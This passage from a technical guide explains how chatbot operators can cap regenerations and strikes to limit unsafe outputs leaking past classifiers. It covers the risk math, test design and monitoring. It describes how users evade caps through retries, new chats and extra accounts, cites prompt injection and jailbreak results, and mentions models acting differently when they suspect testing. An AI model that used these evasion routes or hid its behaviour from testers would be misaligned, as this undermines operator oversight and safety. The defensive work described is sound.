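ContentBot, a writing tool, once introduced limits of 9 generations a minute and 45 an hour to reduce abuse. These rate limits slow a user down but never stop the attempts, so a safety cap needs a total that doesn't reset every hour. In the running example, where each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a leak, someone who used all 45 attempts in one hour would have a 4.4% chance of getting an unsafe answer. Over a day at that rate, the chance would rise to 66%.

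Caps on a single message exist for other purposes. In *What does the one-time limit on Deepen Answer mean?*, Gallina describes an assistant that lets users expand each answer only once, to keep responses easy to follow. The option disappears from the expanded answer, so users can't keep applying it to its own results. A cap on regeneration needs the same precaution, so the service should count every sibling response towards one total.

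### How many attempts to allow

An operator can choose the highest acceptable chance of a leak from one message, R, and work back to the number of attempts. By the compounding formula, the cap N must satisfy

1 − (1 − pm)^N ≤ R

This is the same as (1 − pm)^N ≥ 1 − R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − pm) ≥ ln(1 − R). Because ln(1 − pm) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

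N ≤ ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − pm)

The operator rounds the result down. When R and pm are both small, it is close to R / pm.

| Chance of a leak per attempt (pm) | Cap for R = 0.1% | Cap for R = 1% | Cap for R = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 51 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 512 |

The cap includes the original response, so a cap of 10 allows nine retries. A filter that misses a tenth as many unsafe responses allows ten times as many attempts at the same risk. A cap of zero means that even the first response is too risky, which limiting regeneration cannot fix.

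A designer who has already settled on a number of attempts can use the formula in reverse to find out how good the filter must be:

pm ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^(1/N)

To keep the total risk over 20 attempts at or below 1%, pm must be about 0.05% or lower. If the model writes an unsafe draft 2% of the time, the classifier can miss at most 2.5% of those drafts, which is half the miss rate in the running example.

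#### Different caps for different messages

The unsafe-draft rate varies enormously between messages, so a cap based on the average will be too strict for most messages and too loose for a few. The next table shows the caps for three imaginary groups, assuming a 5% miss rate and R at 1%.

| Type of message | Unsafe-draft rate | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as a request to shorten a paragraph | 0.001% | About 20,000 |
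| Borderline | 2% | 10 |
| High-risk | 20% | 1 |

Someone rewriting a paragraph doesn't need a safety cap on regeneration. The service could use the input classifier's score to identify sensitive messages and limit regeneration only for those. But the classifier will sometimes classify a dangerous message as ordinary, so a loose general cap of perhaps 50 attempts is still worth having.

#### The total across all users

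The formula limits the risk from one user and one message. Suppose 10,000 determined users each make 10 attempts at a message with a 0.1% chance of a leak per attempt. Each user has about a 1% chance of getting a leak, but together they make 100,000 attempts and produce about 100 leaks.

If the content is mildly offensive, 100 leaks among 10,000 people who were looking for it may be tolerable. If it is instructions for a weapon, one leak could be too many, because the person who gets it can share it. In that case, the operator should start from the total number of leaks it can accept. For the expected number of leaks in 100,000 attempts to be no more than one, the chance of a leak per attempt (pm) must be 0.001% or lower, which requires a safer model or a better filter as well as a cap.

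### Counting all attempts or only flagged ones

A cap can count every attempt or, like the strike rules described earlier, only those the classifier flags. The next table compares the two for a user willing to make 1,000 attempts, assuming a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Rule | p = 2%, classifier misses 5% | p = 90%, classifier misses 5% | p = 2%, classifier misses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
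| No limit | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Three strikes | 14% | 14% | Almost 100% |
| 20 attempts | 2.0% | 60% | 33% |
| 20 attempts or three strikes, whichever comes first | 2.0% | 14% | 33% |

A three-strike limit works well when most drafts are unsafe, because the classifier soon catches three, but it fails when the classifier catches none. A cap on all attempts still works in that case because it doesn't depend on the classifier, but a cap of 20 is far too high when 90% of drafts are unsafe.

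Using both rules covers more cases than either alone, but the cap on all attempts restricts harmless users more often. Someone who wants 25 versions of a birthday poem will reach a cap of 20 attempts but will almost never collect three flags. This is another reason to keep the cap loose for ordinary messages and tight only for sensitive ones.

### The comparison with login limits

Websites have long faced a similar problem with password guessing. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), generally allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one login method on one account. The service must then disable that method until the user links it to the account again.

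NIST chose a limit of 100 attempts to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account, and gives the example of a six-digit code. Each guess at the code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so 100 guesses have about a 0.01% chance of success. A PIN that unlocks a security device may have as few as four digits, and NIST allows only 10 failed attempts at it. The next table compares these limits with the running example, assuming every attempt is an independent random guess.

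| Method | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Limit | Chance of success within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 0.0001% | 100 | 0.01% |
| Four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 10 | 0.1% |
| Fingerprint or face, with detection of fakes | 0.01% | 100 | 1.0% |
| Regenerated response | 0.1% | 10 | 1.0% |

A chatbot that copied NIST's limit of 100 attempts would have a 9.5% chance of at least one leak, because each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, a thousand times the chance of guessing a six-digit code. Designers should use NIST's reasoning to calculate their own limit.

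NIST's rules for fingerprint and face login are the most useful model, since a biometric scan, like a safety classifier, can give a wrong result by chance. For systems that can detect fakes, NIST allows 10 failed attempts without a delay. After that, users must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 100 failures, the system must turn off biometric login and offer another method if one is available. A retry button could work the same way, allowing a few attempts without a delay, then adding a delay, and finally blocking retries and offering the user an alternative.

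#### When a limit locks out the wrong person

A login limit lets a stranger lock someone out of their account by deliberately entering wrong passwords. To make this harder, NIST suggests a test for bots or a delay that grows from perhaps 30 seconds to an hour as the account approaches its limit. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a related NIST requirement, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of this risk.

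When several people share one regeneration limit, one person can use up everyone's attempts. This can happen when a family uses one account or when a company's customers all reach the model through one API key.

Deciding when to reset the count is harder for a chatbot than for a login system. NIST recommends ignoring earlier failed attempts after a successful login, because the correct password suggests that the account's owner was typing. A chatbot's response offers no similar evidence about the user. Someone trying to get a harmful response past the filter will get many harmless ones first, so a harmless response shouldn't reset the count.

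The period a limit covers matters as much as the number. An older standard from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, also uses the number 100. But OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks* allows 100 failed attempts an hour, or 2,400 a day. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a leak, 2,400 regenerations would have a 91% chance of producing at least one.

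### Where to count attempts

The service can count attempts per message, conversation, account or organisation. A limit based on a wider count is harder to evade but affects more people who have done nothing wrong.

| Scope | What weakens it | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Rewording the message or starting a new chat | People polishing one piece of text |
| Conversation | Starting a new chat | People who keep a long project in one chat |
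| Account | Opening another account | Heavy users and people who share an account |
| Organisation | Using a different company's product | Everyone else who uses the same product |

As with strikes, a fresh start resets the count, so someone who opens ten chats under a cap of 10 gets 100 attempts.

A cap on all attempts is better suited to a single message than to a whole account, because most people need only a few attempts at one message but make many in total. A person who sends 20 messages a day and regenerates half of the answers once makes 30 attempts on an ordinary day, so an account-wide cap would have to be much higher, perhaps 200. Someone who used all 200 on one unsafe message would have an 18% chance of a leak that day.

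Classifier flags are rare enough that an operator can limit them per conversation or account without stopping most ordinary users. But a fixed limit across a whole organisation would soon cut off any large customer. If a business has 100,000 users who each send ten messages a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 mistaken flags daily. The operator needs to know which end user each flag belongs to, or at least what share of the organisation's requests the classifier flags.

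### What happens at the limit

A delay is the mildest response. If each attempt after the tenth requires a 30-second wait, the next 90 attempts take 45 minutes, which is a nuisance to a person but trivial for a program. A wait that doubles each time, up to an hour, is much stronger. The first seven waits add up to about an hour, and after that the user gets 24 attempts a day. But a month at that rate still gives a 51% chance of a leak, and the user can open another chat or account while waiting. Delays therefore suit content that would do little harm if it leaked.

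A fixed refusal is a standard notice that the service shows without running the model. It ends the risk from further retries of that message because the model writes no new responses. Users can still get around it by rewording the message or opening a new chat, but a service that counts flags across the account can detect some of these attempts. A fixed refusal is the best default for most messages that reach a safety cap because the user loses very little beyond new responses to that message.

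Human reviewers can use context that a count leaves out. They may notice, for example, that a user with ten flagged questions about medicine doses is asking about a patient's prescription. Restarts and extra accounts split a user's attempts into separate records, so the reviewer sees only part of the pattern. Review is also slow and expensive. If one message in 1,000 reached the cap on a service with a million messages a day, reviewers would have 1,000 cases to read daily, some of them private.

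Customer service bots can more easily hand a conversation to a human. Spur's *AI rate limiting* describes a default limit of 20 AI responses in five minutes, after which the conversation goes to a human agent. The limit is meant to save credits, but a business could use the same handover for a safety cap. The agent could then help an honest customer straight away.

Suspension removes the user's access to everything, including work that has nothing to do with the flagged message, so a person should review the case first. It also does little to stop a user who can open another account unnoticed.

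### OpenAI's rules for repeated violations

Under its published rules for developers, OpenAI counts risky requests whether or not they are retries. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by level of risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

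Developers can reduce the risk of losing access for everyone by sending the optional stable user identifiers mentioned earlier, which OpenAI calls safety identifiers. OpenAI recommends hashing each person's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a code that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* says that developers can send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. This helps, but a visitor who starts a new session may get a new ID, so the record may not last.

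If OpenAI suspects that a user is breaking the rules, it may first delay a streamed response until extra checks finish. If the response fails the checks, the user sees none of it. This is a good first step because an honest user who is suspected by mistake only has a short wait.

When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely, and says it currently can't unblock it. It also tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. For now, restrictions on individual identifiers may apply to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, where one leak could do great harm. Even so, an irreversible block is hard to justify, since some of these decisions will be wrong.

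The rules for OpenAI's cybersecurity models are more forgiving. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer sends user identifiers, only the user concerned may lose access, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI admits that its systems may sometimes flag legitimate security research, and customers can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

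### Charging for refused requests

An operator can also discourage repeated attempts through rate limits and charges. Anthropic counts refused requests against a customer's rate limits. When a request goes to a fallback model, each attempt counts against the limits of the model that ran it. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before the model has written anything, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

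The charge applies to refusals about biological harm, help with competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories. It doesn't charge for early refusals in the cyber or general-harms categories. If a classifier stops a response partway, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already streamed, whatever the category.

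The *Key Information* page from SpaceXSI, which sells the Grok models, was updated in October 2026 and lists a fixed charge of $0.05 for each request to its Responses API that its system judges to break the rules before the model generates a response. If the system makes that judgment after the model has generated a response, the customer pays the normal price for the response.

At Grok 4.7's basic rate of $2 per million input tokens, a 400-token message costs $0.0008, and the $0.05 fee is about 60 times as high. A million refused messages would cost $800 if the company billed them like ordinary input, and $50,000 with the fee. Neither charge would discourage someone who retries by hand a few dozen times, but $50,000 would matter to someone running an automated search.

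These charges mainly discourage people from rewording requests, since resending an identical message to a consistent input classifier produces the same result. An unsafe response that gets past the classifier also incurs no extra charge.

Charging for flagged requests can be unfair when the classifier makes many mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 40% of the questions that pharmacists send through a medical app, at $0.05 per flag, the developer would pay $2,000 for 40,000 refusals in every 100,000 questions. Anthropic's rule of charging only where false positives are low is therefore worth copying, as is its promise to keep measuring them, since a classifier's error rate can change.

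Some services don't charge for blocked generations. LTX's *Why was my generation blocked?* says that the company, which offers access to several generation models, automatically returns the credits for a blocked generation. This is fairer to someone whose harmless prompt the filter blocked by mistake, but it means that users lose only time on blocked attempts. A service could combine the two approaches by refunding the first few blocked attempts in a month and charging for later ones.

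### The burden on ordinary users

An average regeneration rate can understate how many honest users would reach a cap, because some people regenerate much more often than others. If a typical user has a 30% chance of asking for another response after each one, only about six in a million of that user's messages would lead to an eleventh attempt. For someone who writes fiction with the chatbot and has an 80% chance of asking again, the figure would be about 11%.

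A cap of 10 could therefore look harmless in the overall statistics while often interrupting one group of customers. Before setting a cap, an operator should use its logs to calculate what share of messages would exceed the cap for each main use of the product. A cap of 20 would reduce the fiction writer's share from 11% to about 1%.

The reaction to Character AI's announcement suggests how much such people care. PiunikaWeb reported that two critical Reddit threads drew about 2,000 and 2,400 upvotes. Some users later argued that swiping was too central to the app to restrict. Those users were objecting to a limit set to cut costs, and might have accepted one that applied only to dangerous content.

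Speed limits cause trouble for heavy users too. *I keep getting a security flag for too many generations too quickly* (GlennWilliams, 2026), a post on Adobe's forum, describes daily warnings while the user was producing large numbers of images, although the user's way of working hadn't changed. Another user had the same problem and waited a minute or two each time. Two reports don't show how common this is, but a system that measures only speed can't always distinguish a fast worker from an automated program.

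### Notices and appeals

A person who reaches a limit needs to know what kind of limit it is. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in May that CHAI, another character chat app, was showing free users the heading "Message Removed" with a wait of 1 to 24 hours. The app was also asking them to buy a subscription for unlimited messages, so the limit was evidently about capacity. Someone who saw only the heading could easily think they had broken a rule.

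If a chatbot caps all attempts, a visible counter can keep the limit from surprising users. University of Pretoria's *Limit replies* (2026) describes a teaching tool that lets instructors limit the length of an AI conversation and shows students a counter as they approach the end. A chatbot could show "3 attempts left" beside the retry button, which would also encourage users to improve their message instead of retrying.

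When regeneration is limited for safety reasons, the notice should give the reason in general terms. Anthropic's API returns a short explanation with many refusals, for example that the request could enable cyber harm, and Anthropic tells developers to display it. The notice shouldn't include the classifier's score or the exact words that triggered it, because those details would help someone testing the filter more than they would help a pharmacist with a legitimate question.

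Suppose the pharmacist asks about dangerous doses and the safety system flags three of the answers. A suitable notice might be: "We've stopped creating new answers to this question because our safety system flagged several earlier ones. This sometimes happens with ordinary medical questions. Your earlier answers are still here, and you can ask us to review the decision." If the restriction ends at a certain time, the notice should include that time.

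The advice users see after a block also affects safety. LTX invites them to change their input or try a different model, which is reasonable when the filter has blocked a harmless image prompt. After several flags in a high-risk category, the same advice would encourage the user to keep trying until something gets through, so the notice should offer a review without suggesting another attempt.

#### Reviewing a mistake

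A developer complained on OpenAI's forum about a warning that gave too little information. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev describes using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to build a feature that exported account records from the company's own software. About a day later, the developer received an automated warning for cyber abuse. The developer appealed and lost, and says OpenAI never identified the prompt or the part of the policy involved.

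The post asks for the conversation that caused the warning, the relevant policy section, and a brief explanation. Someone replied on the forum that they would share the suggestion with the team, but gave no timetable. This is one person's account, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the warning was a mistake. But the request is reasonable, because developers can't avoid another warning if they don't know what caused the first.

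OpenAI already gives more detail when it pauses a chat because its monitoring system suspects that an AI agent has misunderstood its instructions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open the findings, compare them with what they asked for, and continue if they believe the agent acted correctly. In some cases, such as on mobile, OpenAI can't provide a detailed explanation and the chat can't resume.

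That system deals with an agent's mistakes, so the user can reasonably decide whether to go on. A safety cap is meant to restrain the user, so someone else has to make that decision. Like that system, the service can still show which message caused the stop and what kind of problem it found.

Appeals also have to be fast. A week-long review doesn't help someone who needs an answer this afternoon, and a seven-day suspension will already be over if the appeal is decided on the eighth day. When a user asks for a review of a single message, the service could immediately run a more accurate classifier and leave any remaining disputes to a person. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review any account suspension.

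If an appeal succeeds, the service should remove the mistaken flags from the message, conversation and account, and correct any cached verdict. Otherwise the same error can stop the user again. The operator should also record successful appeals by topic to find the topics where the classifier treats harmless questions as dangerous. These records will understate the problem, since many people who hit a mistaken limit will give up without appealing.

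## Testing the arrangement under repeated attempts

The caps and strike rules in the previous sections depend on estimates of how often the model writes unsafe responses and how often the classifier misses them. Those estimates may be wrong, and a programming mistake may reset a count that the designer meant to keep. An operator can check for both problems before launch by sending the same messages repeatedly, as a user would.

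### Testing the whole system

The tester should use the product as customers will get it, with the classifiers, stored flags, limits and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) all switched on. Testing the model alone can give a very different result. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the company's tests of the model, including tests with harmful requests in seven languages. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests through the bare API and to 99.53% with the system prompt from the claude.ai app, so harmful responses were about 11 times as common without the prompt. Neither figure is a leak rate for the finished product, because the tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production.

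A test should make as many attempts as a determined user could. If a service caps each message at 20 attempts but lets people start again in a new chat, a test that includes five chats needs 100 attempts. Testing a service that has only a rate limit may take far more. OpenAI limits some ChatGPT subscribers to 160 messages every three hours, which would allow 1,280 attempts a day.

When a blocked request goes to a fallback model, testers also have to check that model's answer, because that is the answer the user sees.

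The effect of account restrictions needs a separate test. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports an automated attack that got past two companies' classifiers. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and they note that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. The operator should test first with exempt accounts, to find out how well the classifier works on its own, and then with ordinary accounts, to see how much the restrictions help.

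One of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 is fairly close to regeneration. Another AI model tries to get help with cyberattacks, using up to 400 calls. It finds out when the safeguards block a request and can return to an earlier state to try a new approach, as a user can by branching. An automated check confirms whether it achieved its goal. Over eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The description doesn't mention account restrictions. An operator who copies this design should add retries of unchanged messages, since an attacking model may prefer to reword its requests.

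### Reporting results by request and by attempt

Anthropic has published detailed results for repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The percentages don't apply to users pressing retry, because the risk is different, but the same ways of counting can be used for both.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table gives the results with the model's extended reasoning on. Probes check incoming material for hidden instructions, and auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

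| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, with probes | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Browser, no added safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, with auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

A reader who saw only the 0.56% average could easily miss that the attacker succeeded at least once in almost a third of the coding scenarios. The reader couldn't predict that share from the average either. If every scenario had a success rate of 0.56%, the compounding formula would give about 27 scenarios with at least one success, twice the actual number.

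The two measures can also show different gaps between models. In the browser test without added safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 (3.70%) as against Claude Sonnet 5 (0.93%). But the number of scenarios in which any attack succeeded was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5.

These results don't show how much account limits would help. Anthropic calls the conditions deliberately permissive because the attacker gets many attempts at each scenario, whereas in real use repeated attempts make detection more likely.

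Measuring success rates after different numbers of attempts shows how quickly the risk grows. In a 2025 test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the chance of success had stayed at 4.7% for every attempt, the rate within 100 attempts would have been 99%.

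Newer models resist attacks much better. On a later Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

An operator testing regeneration should record, for each message, which attempt first produced a leak and how many leaks followed. The operator can then report the share of messages with at least one leak after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, broken down by topic. When comparing two versions of a system, the operator should allow both the same number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attack methods.

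The tester should keep every response so that people can check the judge's decisions. In one part of the same study, keyword matching counted 96.0% of cases as successful attacks, while a language model judge counted 2.7%. A person should read every apparent leak and a sample of the responses the judge marked safe.

### How many responses to draw

A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the leak rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is r per attempt. The chance of seeing no leak in n independent attempts is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

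(1 − r)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

r ≈ 3 / n

After 300 attempts without a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one leak.

To support a claim that the risk over N attempts is at most R, the tester needs roughly 3N / R clean attempts. The table gives rounded numbers.

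| Attempts a user can make | To support a 5% risk | To support a 1% risk | To support a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

If the test finds one leak, the upper bound rises to about 4.7 / n. Supporting a claim of at most 1% risk over ten attempts then takes about 4,700 test attempts instead of 3,000. The tester should fix the number of test attempts in advance, because someone who keeps adding more until the result looks good enough will sometimes approve an unsafe system by luck.

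#### Counting whole sessions

Strike rules make attempts depend on one another, since an early flag can prevent a later leak. The tester can therefore treat a whole session as one trial. For example, in each session a user might try the same message until the service stops them or they reach ten attempts. If 300 separate sessions produce no leak, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a leak per session is about 1%. This takes up to 3,000 attempts, the same as in the table, but the attempts within a session don't have to be independent.

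#### Choosing the messages

The bound applies only to messages like the ones in the test. If the tester tries 300 messages ten times each, a clean result bounds the average risk across similar messages, but one of them could still be much riskier than the rest. Bounding the risk for a particular message at 1% over ten attempts takes about 3,000 attempts at that message.

Testing too few messages is also a mistake. In the earlier example of clustered misses, the classifier missed every unsafe response to one message in 20. A test with 20 randomly chosen messages has a 36% chance of including none of those messages, however many times the tester tries each one. With 59 messages, that chance falls below 5%.

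The number of scenarios matters in published results too. VentureBeat reported that in one computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injections succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later test of this kind used 14 scenarios. If the earlier test did too, the whole improvement came from three scenarios. In Opus 5's browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios where an attack would succeed.

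A practical plan is to try many messages a few times each, then use most of the remaining attempts on those that produced a flag or a partial answer. The tester should report the two stages separately because the second contains unusually risky messages. Feng and colleagues' estimator can extend the first-stage results to larger numbers of attempts. Larsen's advice on sample sizes is less useful here because it concerns the majority verdict.

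### Checking that the counts survive

A tester can check the counting rules without harmful content. In a test copy of the service, the tester can set the output classifier to flag a made-up word, then ask the model to repeat that word.

Suppose three flags stop further retries in a conversation, and the system counts flags separately for the account. The tester triggers two flags, takes one of the actions below, and then triggers a third.

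| Action after two flags | Correct result after the third |
|---|---|
| Send the same message again | Retries stop |
| Edit the message | Retries stop, because the conversation keeps its count |
| Branch from an earlier message, in the same chat or a new one | Retries stop in the new branch |
| Open an empty new chat | The chat has one flag and the account has three |
| Let the service retry or switch models automatically | Retries stop, although the user pressed nothing |

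The tester should also delete the first conversation and confirm that the account's count remains. Signing in on a second device is another useful check. If the service resets counts after a set period, the tester should try again just before and just after the reset.

A cap on all attempts needs the same checks, plus one with simultaneous requests. If a user has one attempt left and sends ten requests at once, only one should run. A badly written service may read the count for all ten before updating it and let them all through. Testing by hand with the retry button would probably never reveal this.

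### Replaying harmless sessions

A system can pass all of these tests by blocking far too much. To measure overblocking within its privacy rules, the operator can collect real sessions in which people regenerated responses and have reviewers pick out the harmless ones. Software then replays the messages and retries from these sessions through the complete system at their original pace. The operator records how many sessions the system wrongly stops, at which attempt, and whether the user had already received a useful answer.

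Anthropic used a similar approach to look for mistaken blocks in cybersecurity. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older Claude models and used a language model to label which sessions were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 did. A language model is a practical way to sort a large sample, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the classifier, so people should check some of its labels, including those for sessions it rejected as harmful.

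Error rates should be reported separately for each main use of the product. If 1,000 sessions include 50 about medicines and the system wrongly stops 20 of those and no others, the overall error rate is 2%, but 40% of the people asking about medicines lost their retries. The same sample-size rule applies to each use, so showing that the system wrongly stops no more than 1% of pharmacists' sessions takes about 300 of those sessions without a mistake.

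Replaying old sessions doesn't show how often people would retry with the new system. Real users stop when they get a good answer, so if the new system gives one sooner, the later retries in the replay would never have happened. If its answers are worse, people may retry more than they did in the old sessions. Those sessions were also subject to the limits in force at the time, so they can't show how often people would have gone past an old cap. A small trial with real users can fill some of these gaps.

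The operator should repeat the replay whenever it changes a model, classifier, threshold or system prompt. The system prompt that made Fable 5.1 safer on claude.ai also raised its refusal rate for harmless requests on sensitive topics from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic temporarily gave Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin while it works to reduce false positives, so the right retry limits could change again when that margin narrows.

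### What to log

For each attempt, the service should record:

- codes for the message, conversation, branch and account, with the branch it came from
- the attempt number, and whether the attempt came from the retry button, a resend, an edit, an automatic retry or a fallback
- the versions of the model, system prompt and classifiers
- the classifier scores and thresholds, and whether the input verdict came from the cache
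- the flag counts before and after the attempt
- the outcome, the reason for it, and whether the user saw any text before a flag
- the time, and the result of any appeal

Most of these records don't need the text of the conversation, so the operator can keep them longer than the text itself.

The log should carefully record the reason for each outcome, distinguishing refusals, input blocks, output blocks, limits and technical faults. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused at random 42% of the time. The researchers withdrew the figure after finding that they had counted capacity failures in Anthropic's API as refusals. An operator who made the same mistake could think the model was stopping harmful requests when the service was overloaded.

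### What to monitor after launch

Pre-launch tests can differ from real use, partly because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The operator can keep checking its logs for failures after launch.

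| Live measure | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| Responses shown without a classifier verdict | The filter is down, or retries skip it |
| Share of responses flagged, by attempt number | A sudden drop after the first attempt suggests that retries use different settings |
| Attempts above the cap | A count has reset, or simultaneous requests got through |
| Flags per account across all chats | A user is starting again to clear the count |
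| Known unsafe examples that pass the classifier | The classifier has become less accurate |
| Successful appeals, by topic | The classifier is flagging harmless questions |

The number of blocks is harder to interpret. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are equally robust. A drop like this could come from fewer mistaken blocks or from more missed harmful requests. An operator who sees one should run the classifier on a fixed set of known unsafe examples and compare the results with the previous version's.

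That set also needs new examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) studied ten months of real conversations and found that detectors trained only once eventually fail as attacks change. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the share of attacks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If an output classifier's miss rate rose from 0.3% to 4%, the chance of a leak over 100 attempts would rise from 0.6% to 7.7%, with p at 2%.

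UK AISI recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because checking one interaction at a time can miss a persistent attacker. The attack it studied was hard to stop in any single exchange but set off many flags overall. For a chatbot with a retry button, the account-level flag counts described earlier can do this monitoring. The operator should compare each account with others that have similar use, since busier accounts will collect more mistaken flags.

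Reviewers should also read some responses that passed the classifier, since a count of flagged responses doesn't include the unsafe ones the classifier missed. A purely random sample would be inefficient, because if one displayed response in 100,000 is unsafe, reading 1,000 gives only a 1% chance of finding any. Reviewers can find far more by reading responses that passed after the classifier flagged another response to the same prompt. In the earlier example of automatic retries, 23% of the responses that passed on the third attempt were unsafe, so a reviewer who read 20 of them would expect to find four or five unsafe responses.
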